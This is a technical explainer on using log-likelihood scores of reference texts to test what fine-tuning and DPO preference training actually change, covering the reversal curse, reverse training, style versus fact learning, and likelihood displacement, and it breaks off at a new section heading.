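Fine-tuning could have made the correct answer more likely and still left accuracy at 0%, because greedy decoding outputs only the most likely token at each step. After the matching description, the correct name had an average log-probability of about −10.5 in most runs, or a probability of roughly one in 36,000, so even a hundredfold increase would almost certainly have left the answers unchanged.

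Berglund and colleagues therefore scored the names directly, for the 30 people whose names came first in training. For each person, they averaged the log-probability of the correct name after each of the ten test prompts. They did the same for a randomly chosen wrong name from the fine-tuning set, so each run produced 30 values for correct names and 30 for random ones.

They compared the two sets of values with a paired t-test, which checks whether the averages differ, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether the values could come from the same distribution. The margins in this table are the correct name's average minus the random name's:

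| Model size | Correct name | Random name | Margin | p, t-test | p, Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | −10.69 | −10.54 | −0.15 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 350M | −10.71 | −10.28 | −0.43 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| 350M | −11.12 | −10.15 | −0.97 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 1.3B | −10.31 | −9.32 | −0.99 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 1.3B | −9.93 | −9.65 | −0.28 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 1.3B | −11.43 | −10.98 | −0.45 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
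| 6.7B | −10.41 | −9.61 | −0.80 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 6.7B | −10.56 | −10.00 | −0.56 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 6.7B | −10.20 | −9.26 | −0.94 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 175B | −10.47 | −10.28 | −0.19 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 175B | −19.49 | −18.79 | −0.70 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 175B | −10.87 | −11.15 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

None of the 12 runs showed a significant difference on either test at the usual threshold of 0.05.

This is stronger evidence than the wrong answers alone. If the correct name had become much more likely without reaching first place, it would usually have outscored a random name, but it did not. The comparison is also useful when one run has unusual scores. In the second run of the largest model, both names scored about 9 nats lower than in the other runs, but the margin between them was similar. The correct names' scores alone would have suggested a large effect of the random seed.

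Accuracy in the opposite order also stayed near zero across 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3, and with a larger training set of 40,000 documents. A related experiment trained Llama 1 models on instructions about how to answer particular questions. Accuracy on questions without worked examples was above 80% when the question came before the answer in the instruction, but below 7% when the answer came first.

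### What the null result leaves open

With only 30 people per run, the tests could have missed a small effect. A rough calculation from the margins and p-values gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.9 to 1.4 nats for the margin in the last run in the table, so the correct name could have been up to four times as likely as a random one. The run before it is less precise, with an upper limit of about 2.5 nats, or a factor of twelve. Both limits are far below the gain of around 10 nats that the models would have needed to produce the names reliably. But testing whether fine-tuning left any trace at all would require more people. Four times as many would halve the width of the interval.

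The correct name scored lower than the random name in 11 of the 12 runs, and the average margin was −0.5 nats. If the runs were independent and there were no real difference, a split this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time. The runs all use the same 30 people, so they aren't independent and the real probability is higher.

The comparison names may explain it. They came from the fine-tuning set, which also includes people whose names followed their descriptions. A model learns to write those names after any description, which could make some of the wrong names more likely and hide a small gain for the right ones. The tester can cancel this out, as with Wednesday and Thursday, by using each person's name as the wrong answer for someone else in the same group.

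A smaller experiment by Berglund and colleagues comes close to this design. They trained Llama 7B on 30 wordings of the fact about Daphne Barrington, using a method that trains only some extra input and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. They then compared the loss on her name after her own description with the loss after other people's descriptions. Since both losses are for the same name, its general popularity can't affect the result. The two losses were very similar on average over ten seeds. This agrees with the main result, although the experiment covers only one person and uses an unusual training method.

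A null result also can't show that a model failed to infer the reversed fact. Berglund and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict what people would write, not what is true, so a model could make the inference without its probabilities reflecting it. They argue that the result is still a failure, because people often state the same fact in both orders, and a model that had learned this pattern would assign the reversed sentence a higher probability after training on the original.

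Facts in the training data may also affect sentences that don't resemble them. In *Tell, don't show* (2023), Meinke and Evans found small shifts in probability that point to partial learning from stated facts.

### The same facts in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-3 and Llama 1, which are now old, and compared fine-tuning with putting the facts in the prompt only as a side experiment. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made that comparison the focus of *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. They then scored several candidate answers by likelihood, without listing them in the prompt, and counted how often the right one scored highest.

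| Training material | Test | Result with the material in the prompt, compared with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The invented people from *The Reversal Curse* | The right name among four | Near perfect, against near zero |
| 100 comparisons of made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp | Somewhat better |
| 69 syllogisms about made-up things | The right conclusion among six | Much better, though fine-tuning beat chance |
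| 2,200 short articles about 110 categories with made-up names | Reversals and chains of inference | Better on most tests, but hardly at all on categories with a single stated fact |

The near-zero score on the invented people is odd, because guessing among four names would be right 25% of the time, and the model scored close to that before fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model always preferred names that had followed a description in training, whatever description the prompt contained. This makes the suspicion about the comparison names in the earlier experiment more plausible. It also shows that a model can score far below chance because some wrong names are easier for it, not because it has learned that the right names are wrong. Wrong names with the same training history as the right ones would probably have brought the score back to about 25%.

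The articles about made-up categories had better wrong answers. If the right answer was "gruds are rony", a wrong one might be "gruds are zept", where "zept" was true of some other category in the data. The fine-tuned model had seen both adjectives in training, so it couldn't choose correctly just by favoring a familiar word. The clinic could test its new address in the same way, using another clinic's address that appears equally often in the letters as the wrong answer.

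Fine-tuning alone did produce some correct reversals on this material. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model could also have used related facts to make them. For example, a separate sentence stating that eagles have wings may help a model get from "birds include eagles" to "eagles are a type of bird". The reversal curse is therefore clearest for isolated facts, and a tester who sees a successful reversal should check what else the training data contained about the subject.

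In the syllogisms, a model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high likelihood to "All X include Z" merely because the words go together. If "some" replaces "all", the same association leads to an invalid conclusion. A test of whether fine-tuning taught a rule of inference should include cases where the association and the rule give different results.

Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, and they concede that nonsense words may have made the tasks harder. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model did worse with very long contexts. Their comparison still helps explain a low score after fine-tuning. If the model succeeds with the facts in its prompt but fails without them, the test questions are fair and the facts didn't transfer. If it fails both ways, the questions may be too hard or badly worded.

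The model's ability to draw inferences from its prompt can also be used to improve fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training material, then added these to the fine-tuning data. This improved performance across their datasets, in many cases beyond what the model achieved with the training material in its prompt.

### Training on reversed text

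A more mechanical repair is to train on each text twice, once as written and once backwards. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tests several ways of reversing. Reversing word by word also reverses the words within names, so one version keeps names whole. It turns "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" into "*A Journey Through Time* of director the is Daphne Barrington". Another version cuts the text at random into segments of up to 25 tokens and reverses their order, with a special marker between segments. In both versions the model still reads from left to right, but it has to predict the name after the description.

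They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on invented people and counted an answer as correct if the target appeared within the first 64 tokens:

| Fine-tuning method | Name from description, trained name first | Description from name, trained description first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| With reversed copies, names kept whole | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| With reversed copies, random segments | 99.0% | 70.0% |

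Accuracy in the original order barely fell. With random segments, it dropped from 80.3% to 78.3% for descriptions and rose from 96.0% to 99.0% for names.

The model could evidently store the facts in a form that works in both directions, but ordinary fine-tuning never required it to. Berglund and colleagues sketch the same explanation for the reversal curse. Each training step improves the prediction of B from A, whether or not the model will later have to predict A from B.

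Reversed copies give the model each fact in the missing direction, but that isn't the same as teaching it the rule that such facts are reversible. The original experiment included 30 people in both orders to teach this rule, and the model didn't learn it. To test whether a model has learned the rule, a developer would have to leave the reversed copies of some facts out of training and score the model on those copies.

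Even when the reversed copies kept names whole, the model produced only 6.0% of descriptions. Golovneva and colleagues checked only generated text, so the log-likelihoods of the descriptions the model missed may have risen by many nats or not at all. A developer deciding whether to train for longer could find out by comparing the likelihood of each person's description with the likelihoods of other people's descriptions.

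Another of their experiments shows which tokens to score. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, along with reversed copies that kept each name intact. Given all the other details of a biography, the model produced the right full name 99.0% of the time. Asked for the last name alone, it was right 0.3% of the time. Apparently it could produce the last name only after writing the first. So when a full name is scored, a high probability for "Barrington" after "Daphne" may show only that the model has learned to pair the two names. The first token of the name is better evidence that the model has connected the name with the description.

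The prompt matters just as much. The same model almost never found the name when given only a birth date, but it succeeded when given three or more details. A tester who used only birth dates would have concluded that reverse training had failed completely.

### Style quickly, facts slowly

The invented people make clean tests because each fact about them is separate. Developers more often fine-tune on a large body of specialist text, which raises the average log-likelihood of similar text. In *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, Zhang and Wu (2024) measured how much of this increase comes from facts and how much from the text's topic and style.

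They took 1,000 abstracts of biomedical papers from the PubMed database and had ChatGPT rewrite each one in several ways, changing one aspect at a time. One rewrite moved the abstract to a subject such as art or finance but kept its structure. Another replaced the biomedical terms with other, randomly chosen ones. Two more kept the content but put it in a casual style or turned it into rap. The difference between the average log-likelihoods of the originals and of one kind of rewrite measures how strongly a model favours the original topic, facts or style. This difference is in effect a margin, with the original serving as the correct text.

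Llama 2 13B already favoured the originals before fine-tuning. Its perplexities are below, with the differences converted to nats per token:

| Version of the abstracts | Perplexity | Originals' advantage per token |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.66 | – |
| Casual style | 6.20 | 0.09 |
| Rap | 8.13 | 0.36 |
| Another topic | 9.04 | 0.47 |
| Biomedical terms replaced | 9.29 | 0.50 |

Zhang and Wu then fine-tuned this model, its 7-billion-parameter sibling and GPT-2 XL on up to a million abstracts. The advantage of the biomedical topic and the academic style grew considerably. The advantage of the correct terms grew more slowly and accounted for only a small part of the total improvement on PubMed text. In smaller experiments on court opinions and reviews of car products, the advantage of topic and style also grew more than that of the correct terms.

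Topic and style differed from facts in several other ways:

- The change in topic and style was strongest in the first ten tokens of a text, and the models picked it up from between 1,000 and 10,000 abstracts. The change in facts was spread more evenly over the text.
- LoRA fine-tuning with as little as 0.04% of the number of parameters in the model changed topic and style about as much as full fine-tuning did. It held back the learning of facts when there was a lot of training data.
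- A higher learning rate strengthened the shift in topic and style but did nothing for facts. It also did more damage elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 2 7B scored 46.6% before training on a million abstracts, 46.5% after training at the lowest of three rates and 42.1% at the highest.

The shop's model showed the same pattern on a small scale, since it learned the wording of the emails but not the delivery rule. When log-likelihoods rise quickly on new specialist text, a developer should assume that most of the early gain comes from topic and style. It also helps to put an opening sentence in the right style before each reference text and leave that sentence out of the score, because the opening tokens account for so much of the change.

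Facts account for a small share of the gain partly because a change of style affects nearly every token, while a fact may depend on only a few. Suppose that 10 tokens in a 200-token abstract state facts and gain 1 nat each, while the other 190 gain 0.1 nats each. The facts then account for only about a third of the total gain, although each factual token gained ten times as much as each of the others. Zhang and Wu's result describes what drives the average over whole documents, and a test that scores only the answer tokens could show that the model learned the facts better than this average suggests.

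Their rewritten facts are also an imprecise test. In one published example, a study of vaccination in kidney transplant patients becomes a study of "Brain Tumor Recipients", some with "brain-pancreas" grafts, but all the percentages stay the same. A model could prefer the original because its terms belong together, without having learned anything about what the study found. A better test of that would change only the result, for example by lowering the share of patients who responded to the vaccine from 65% to 35%. However, Zhang and Wu found that the advantage of the correct terms followed much the same curve as the model's accuracy on clinical exam questions, so it does seem to track medical knowledge to some extent.

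### Rules tested on sums outside the training data

Testing whether a model has learned a rule requires cases that were not in the training data and a way to distinguish learning the rule from guessing correctly. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) presents ready-made software for this. The manual explains the method but reports no findings, so it is useful here as a test design.

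For each of the 81 additions from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, the toolkit uses every model to score each whole number from 2 to 36 as the answer. The score is the summed log-probability of the number and the line break that ends the answer, so the score for "2" doesn't include the probability of "20". The toolkit then converts the 35 scores for each addition into probabilities that add up to one.

A small model (135 million to 1.5 billion parameters) first trains on the correct sums. A copy of it then trains on one invented wrong answer for each addition, so that 3 + 4 might always equal 29. A copy of that second model trains on the correct sums again, but for only 57 of the 81 additions. If the other 24 also return to their correct answers, the model has recovered more than the sums it saw, whereas if they keep their invented answers, the correction changed only the sums it included. The toolkit also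 scores the correct sum under the model trained on wrong answers, which helps show whether that model lost the original arithmetic or still ranks the correct answer just below the invented one.

Other copies of the model learn rules from the same 57 additions. The simple rules add 18 or 3 to the correct sum. Each rule has a control model, which trains on answers from a similar range that follow no rule. For example, the control for "add 3" trains on sums with a random number from 1 to 3 added. A model that had learned only to add a small number would be right about a third of the time.

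A simple rule is still a weak test, because a model that can already add only needs to shift its answers by a constant. The toolkit therefore includes a more arbitrary rule, in which the answer is the sum plus 18 if the first number is at least as large as the second, and the sum plus 9 otherwise. For example, 5 + 3 gives 26 and 3 + 5 gives 17. The control for this rule trains on the same additions with their answers shuffled.

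For this rule, the toolkit also tallies the amounts the model added to the sums. If the model added 18 where it should have added 9, it may have learned both amounts but not when to use each. If it added nothing, it used ordinary arithmetic. A plain count of errors wouldn't distinguish these two mistakes, which require different training data.

With only 24 additions, the exact 95% confidence interval for a model's true success rate extends to 14% even if the model gets none right. The toolkit compares a rule with its control using Fisher's exact test, which gives a p-value of 0.055 for four right answers against none and 0.025 for five against none. A model that had partly learned the rule could easily get fewer than five right. In that case, the average probability of the right answer is more informative than the number of right answers.

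The probabilities are also relative to the 35 candidates, and a model might put nearly all of its actual probability on text that isn't a number. The toolkit keeps the original log-probabilities, so the tester can add up the actual probabilities of the 35 answers and see how much of the model's total probability they cover.

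## Preferences that preference training did not teach

Preference training aims to make better answers more likely relative to worse ones. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often trained open models of the time gave the better answer of a pair the higher likelihood, a share it calls ranking accuracy. Most of the models scored below 60% on common collections of pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

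### What DPO rewards

Early preference training had two stages. Developers fitted a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then fine-tuned the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, its loss is

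L = −log σ( β [log p_f(y⁺ | x) − log p_s(y⁺ | x)] − β [log p_f(y⁻ | x) − log p_s(y⁻ | x)] )

Here p_f is the fine-tuned model, p_s is the starting model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer chooses β, and with a larger β, a smaller change from the starting model gives the same loss.

The brackets contain the rises in log-likelihood of the preferred and rejected answers. The difference between these rises is the margin gain G, so the loss is −log σ(βG). DPO therefore rewards an increase in the margin wherever the margin started, because the loss doesn't include the margin itself.

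Suppose the starting model gives the preferred answer −100 nats and the rejected one −80, and training moves them to −98 and −88. With β = 0.1:

| | Preferred | Rejected | Margin | Margin gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −80 | −20 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After training | −98 | −88 | −10 | 10 | 0.313 |
| Level (one possibility) | −96 | −96 | 0 | 20 | 0.127 |

The loss has fallen by more than half, but the rejected answer is still about 22,000 times as probable as the preferred one. The preferred answer would have to gain another 10 nats on the rejected one for the two to be equally probable, and the push from the loss weakens as the gain grows. The push falls to 54% of its initial strength at a gain of 10 nats and to 24% at 20 nats.

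Chen and colleagues prove that if the starting model favours the rejected answer by c nats, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is at or below −log σ(βc). If the starting model instead favours the chosen answer by 20 nats, the pair stays correctly ranked until its loss rises above 2.127. A loss of 0.313 can therefore belong to a correctly or a wrongly ranked pair, so the average loss over a dataset is a poor measure of how many pairs the model ranks correctly.

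Some pairs are practically impossible to correct. In one conversation about internet privacy services, the preferred reply is a long paragraph of advice and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The starting model, Pythia 2.8B, gave the short reply a log-likelihood 457.6 nats higher. With β = 0.1, the loss on this pair would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ before the preferred reply became the more likely one. After training, the loss averaged 3.05 over three runs, above the 0.693 at which every pair begins, so in at least one run the gap in favour of the short reply had grown.

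A tester reading reports on DPO should also distinguish ranking accuracy from reward accuracy, the share of pairs whose margin has grown. The pair in the table is a success by reward accuracy but a failure by ranking accuracy. Both measures are legitimate, but Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because users receive samples from the fine-tuned model, not from the ratio between two models.

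### Ranking accuracy in 2024

Chen and colleagues scored 16 open models on 1,000 random pairs from each of six datasets. One of these was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose the better of two replies from a chat assistant. The table compares four families of models on its test pairs, using both total log-likelihoods and averages per token:

| Model | Per token, before | Per token, after | Total, before | Total, after |
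|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B | 51.8% | 51.4% | 46.7% | 46.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | 49.5% | 50.9% | 46.2% | 46.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 52.0% | 46.3% | 46.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 51.9% | 52.5% | 46.5% | 46.7% |

For Tulu and Zephyr, "before" and "after" refer to DPO alone. For Llama and Gemma, "before" is the base model, so the comparison also covers supervised fine-tuning. No score changed by more than 1.4 points, which is less than the standard error of a single percentage from 1,000 pairs (about 1.6 points). The totals fall below 50% mainly because preferred answers tend to be longer.

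Scores were much higher on one dataset of machine-written pairs, where Zephyr scored 95.1% per token after DPO. But it had already scored 94.3% before DPO, Gemma's base model scored 93.1%, and GPT-2, from 2019, scored 81.5%. The models therefore ranked most of these pairs correctly before any preference training.

These figures come from older models, all released by 2024 and with at most about 7 billion parameters. Newer models may well rank such pairs better. In the 2026 paper on pairwise reference alignment, instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models, but instruction tuning usually includes supervised fine-tuning, so the difference can't all be attributed to preference training. The arithmetic of the DPO loss, however, doesn't depend on the model.

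A low score on somebody else's dataset is also weak evidence about training, since the developers of many of these models didn't say what they had trained on. Chen and colleagues therefore ran DPO themselves, training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF three times each and tracking 1,000 pairs from the training data.

In the Pythia run that they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily. Yet when the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened margins that were already positive. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

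Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone didn't raise ranking accuracy much either. This is less surprising, because training without the rejected answers gives the model no information about which of two answers is better.

### What perfect training would achieve

A wrong ranking doesn't always mean that DPO failed. Chen and colleagues worked out where the margin would end up if training minimised the loss perfectly and the data recorded what share of people, α, prefer y⁺:

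M(ideal) = M(starting) + (1/β) log(α / (1 − α))

RLHF and DPO both rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has an underlying quality score and that the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between the two answers' scores.

Take the pair that starts at a margin of −20 nats, with β = 0.1:

| Share who prefer y⁺ | Ideal margin gain | Ideal final margin |
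|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | −15.9 |
| 75% | 11.0 | −9.0 |
| 90% | 22.0 | +2.0 |

If three in four people prefer y⁺, perfect training still leaves the rejected answer 9 nats ahead, because training adds the specified preference to a strong bias the model already had. A lower β would allow more change. With β = 0.01, the same 75% preference would shift the gap by 110 nats in favor of y⁺.

Real models still fell far short of this standard. Chen and colleagues calculated the ideal accuracy on pairs from AlpacaFarm, which includes four raters' separate votes. They didn't know every model's β, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. With total log-likelihoods, Zephyr scored 42%, against a median ideal of 99% and a minimum of 90%. Gemma scored 40%, against a median of 93% and a minimum of 67%. Averaging the log-likelihoods per token narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Llama 2, for example,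 scored 53% against a median of 97%.

This comparison sets a high standard, because the ideal figure is for a model trained perfectly on these pairs, which the real models had probably never seen. Four votes also give only a rough estimate of what people in general prefer. When all four agreed, the researchers had to replace a share of zero with 0.001 to keep the formula finite. The result from their own training runs is better evidence, because those pairs came from the training data.

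### Why the preferred answer can become less likely

The DPO loss does not require the preferred answer to gain probability. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls from −100 to −105 nats while the rejected answer's falls from −80 to −95, the margin gain is again 10 nats and the loss is again 0.313.

Ren and Sutherland extended their study of supervised fine-tuning to DPO, again tracking the likelihoods of preferred, rejected, reworded and unrelated answers. They found that running DPO for too long makes even the preferred answers less likely. They call the mechanism the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an already unlikely answer, it also lowers the probability of nearly everything else. The lost probability goes to whatever was already most likely.

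The effect follows from the same arithmetic as in supervised fine-tuning, with the directions of the score changes reversed. The rejected token's score falls, and every other token's score rises in proportion to its probability, so the most probable of those other tokens gains the most.

Suppose a model is about to reply to a complaint and the developer prefers that it start with "Sorry". The table shows the result of one large training step that only pushes down a rejected token. In one case the rejected token is "Ugh", which the model would hardly ever write, and in the other it is "Thanks", the most likely first token.

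| First word | Before | After pushing down "Ugh" | After pushing down "Thanks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 0.800 | 0.887 | 0.743 |
| Sorry (preferred) | 0.150 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| Hello | 0.049 | 0.026 | 0.058 |
| Ugh | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |

"Ugh" already had almost no probability, so pushing it down freed very little, and the probability "Thanks" gained came from "Sorry". Pushing down "Thanks" freed more, and some of it could go to "Sorry". Ren likewise concludes that the squeeze becomes stronger when the rejected answer is already unlikely.

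The table leaves out DPO's upward push on the preferred answer. If the upward and downward pushes act on the same position after the same text, their effects on the scores of all other tokens cancel, and "Sorry" becomes more likely. But two answers of ordinary length soon diverge. After that, the downward push acts alone on the rejected answer's tokens, because they follow text that the preferred answer doesn't contain. The model uses the same parameters everywhere, so the damage can spread to the preferred answer.

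This helps to explain why the source of the rejected answers matters. If developers take pairs from an old dataset or from other models, many of the rejected answers will be ones that their own model would never write. Answers sampled from the model during training are already likely under that model, so lowering their probability does less harm. Ren and Sutherland offer this kind of explanation for why it helps to train a model on its own fresh samples. They also suggest that the concentration of probability may be why some fine-tuned models keep repeating simple phrases.

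Later work has refined this explanation. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, traces the squeeze to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already scores far below the preferred ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the downward push often remains large and noisy. The paper attributes the problem to this unregulated push, not to preference training itself. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that downward pushes make errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and proposes a training method that penalises sharp curvature.

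There is also an argument that the fall is unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a thesis that reviews this literature, describes a result linking the fall to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. If answers come from the starting model, any other model gives them a lower log-likelihood on average.

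Suppose the starting model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes this to 0.8 for the preferred answer and 0.2 for the other. The average log-likelihood of the starting model's samples falls from −0.69 to −0.92, although the preferred answer has become more likely. So the argument applies to preferred answers only if the starting model already produces them in about the same proportions as the preference data, as it might after supervised fine-tuning on those answers. For other data, the likelihood of preferred answers often falls, but it does not have to.

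### Where the probability goes

If the preferred and rejected answers both lose probability, other answers must gain it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) investigated which ones in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answers' likelihood during preference training. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

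They used the simplest set-up they could find. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then applied DPO to a single prompt with a single pair of tokens. The probabilities below are averages over ten runs with different prompts, taken where the preferred token had fallen furthest:

| Model | Preferred / rejected | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
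|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes / No | 0.96 to 0.27 | "Yes" and "yes" after a space |
| OLMo 1B | No / Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No / Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes", with and without a space |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

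When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability mostly moved to other spellings of the preferred word. In Llama 3, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, largely because the model switched to a different capitalization of the word. A tester who scored only "Yes" would miss this and report a collapse. When the two tokens had similar meanings, the probability often moved to a word with the opposite meaning, so training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it say "Yes".

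Researchers had earlier attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples or the supervised stage. None of these is necessary, because displacement occurred with one prompt and one-token answers, and also in base models that had skipped the supervised stage.

The squeezing effect doesn't explain these cases well either. It should raise the probability of the most likely answer, but in several of these runs the preferred token was the most likely one and its probability still collapsed. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space* nevertheless treats "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as names for the same phenomenon.

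Razin and colleagues instead point to how a model represents words. Its last layer stores a vector for each token and scores the token by multiplying that vector with a second vector that summarises the text so far. Training on a pair moves the summary vector in the direction of the difference between the two token vectors, so whatever the two token vectors have in common cancels out.

Suppose the vectors have two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for how common the word is. "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−2, −1) and "Yes" is (2, 1.5). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2), which is zero for agreement. Adding it to the summary raises the score of "No" by 2, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 3. If the probabilities of "No", "Yes" and "Never" were 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01, they become about 0.69, 0.31 and almost zero. The loss improves because the gap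 between the scores of "No" and "Never" has grown, but the probability of "Yes", the wrong answer, has more than doubled.

For longer answers, the model's internal vectors at each position matter too. Razin and colleagues add these up over each answer to get H⁺ for the preferred answer and H⁻ for the rejected one. Their similarity score, CHES, is the inner product of H⁺ and H⁻ minus the squared length of H⁺. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. On two public preference datasets, CHES identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures did not. A tester can calculate CHES from the starting model before training.

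Minimal pairs make good tests, but they may be risky as DPO training data because the model is likely to represent the two texts in a pair similarly.

When Razin and colleagues used preference training to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate fell because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the preference pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss. Researchers have also found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

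A test with only the preferred and rejected answers could easily miss such a failure, since the margin between them may grow throughout. The tester needs to score at least one more reference text under both models, such as an answer that complies with the unsafe request. Rewordings of the preferred answer help distinguish harmless displacement from dangerous displacement. If the refusal's log-likelihood falls by 5 nats while its rewordings become more likely, the model may have only changed its phrasing. The displacement is dangerous if all the refusals become less likely and the compliant answer becomes more likely.

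### Better samples without better rankings

The main objection is that likelihood doesn't measure quality. Developers want a model that writes good answers, and preference training might achieve this without changing the order of any fixed pair. In the worked example, the preferred answer started with a probability of about 10⁻⁴³ and the rejected one with about 10⁻³⁵. Nobody will ever sample either answer, so users can't notice which is more likely. They might notice that training on thousands of such pairs has made the model politer or more thorough.

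Chen and colleagues accept much of this and don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They also tested how it relates to win rate, which is how often a judge prefers one model's answers to another's. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and, at various stages, had GPT-4 judge 500 of its answers against the starting model's. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model moved further from the starting model, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving.

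Chen and colleagues then varied the starting model's influence by changing the loss to −log σ(β[M(fine-tuned) − γ M(starting)]). Ordinary DPO has γ = 1. With γ = 0, the loss depends only on the fine-tuned model's margin, so the starting model's ranking errors no longer hinder training. They trained models with nine values of γ from 0 to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction only when γ was at least 1.25, which kept the model closer to the starting model. They suspect that increasing the margins too much damages the general writing ability the model acquired before fine-tuning. Training for longer to improve ranking accuracy might therefore make the model worse.

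Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, give the objection a mathematical form. If preference training works perfectly, the log-likelihood of an answer under the trained model is

log p_f(y) = log p_s(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

where r(y) is the answer's reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For a large enough collection of samples from the trained model, the average of the left side is almost certain to be close to a fixed number. The two averages on the right must then add up to a fixed number as well, so a collection with a higher average reward has a lower average log-likelihood under the *starting* model. If the sum has to be −100 nats, a collection that averages −120 under the starting model has an average r/β of 20, and one that averages −125 has 25.

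The test used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had gone through RLHF, which wrote 2,000 answers under each of 25 combinations of sampling rule and temperature. Across 50,000 collections of these answers, average reward and average log-likelihood under the starting model had a correlation of −0.93. The collections were all drawn from the same 25 sets of answers, so they provide less evidence than 50,000 independent collections would. Across individual answers, reward and log-likelihood were positively related, with a rank correlation of +0.38. This reversal between individual answers and collections is an example of Simpson's paradox.

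The result is a good reason not to judge preference training by whether the model's samples are still probable under the starting model. It gives less support to the broader claim that likelihood is unrelated to quality, because it doesn't cover the likelihoods that the *trained* model gives to good and bad answers, and it measures quality with a reward model, which can be wrong. Tan and colleagues' equation implies that, for a given prompt, the margin between two answers should grow by the difference in their rewards divided by β. The equation therefore doesn't explain why a model's margins would fail to grow on pairs where the difference in reward is clear.

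How much the objection matters depends on the claim being made about the model. Win rates are the right evidence that people will like its answers, but they can't establish that it has learned to favour one kind of answer over another. That matters if the model will be used to rank other models' answers or to choose its own training data. Chen and colleagues warn that ranking errors could then reinforce themselves. In the refusal experiment, the lost likelihood also showed up directly in what the model wrote.

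A tester can also choose pairs to which the objection hardly applies. For example, the developer of the complaints model could score "Sorry" and "Thanks" as the first word of a reply, because customers will see replies that begin with each. For such pairs, the margin gain shows whether training moved the model in the intended direction, and the final margin shows whether it moved far enough.

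## Context and variety missing from fine-tuned output

Scoring reference texts can reveal two failures that a fluent reply can hide. The model may have ignored the earlier conversation, or it may give the same answer nearly every time when several are valid.

### Keeping the reply and changing the conversation

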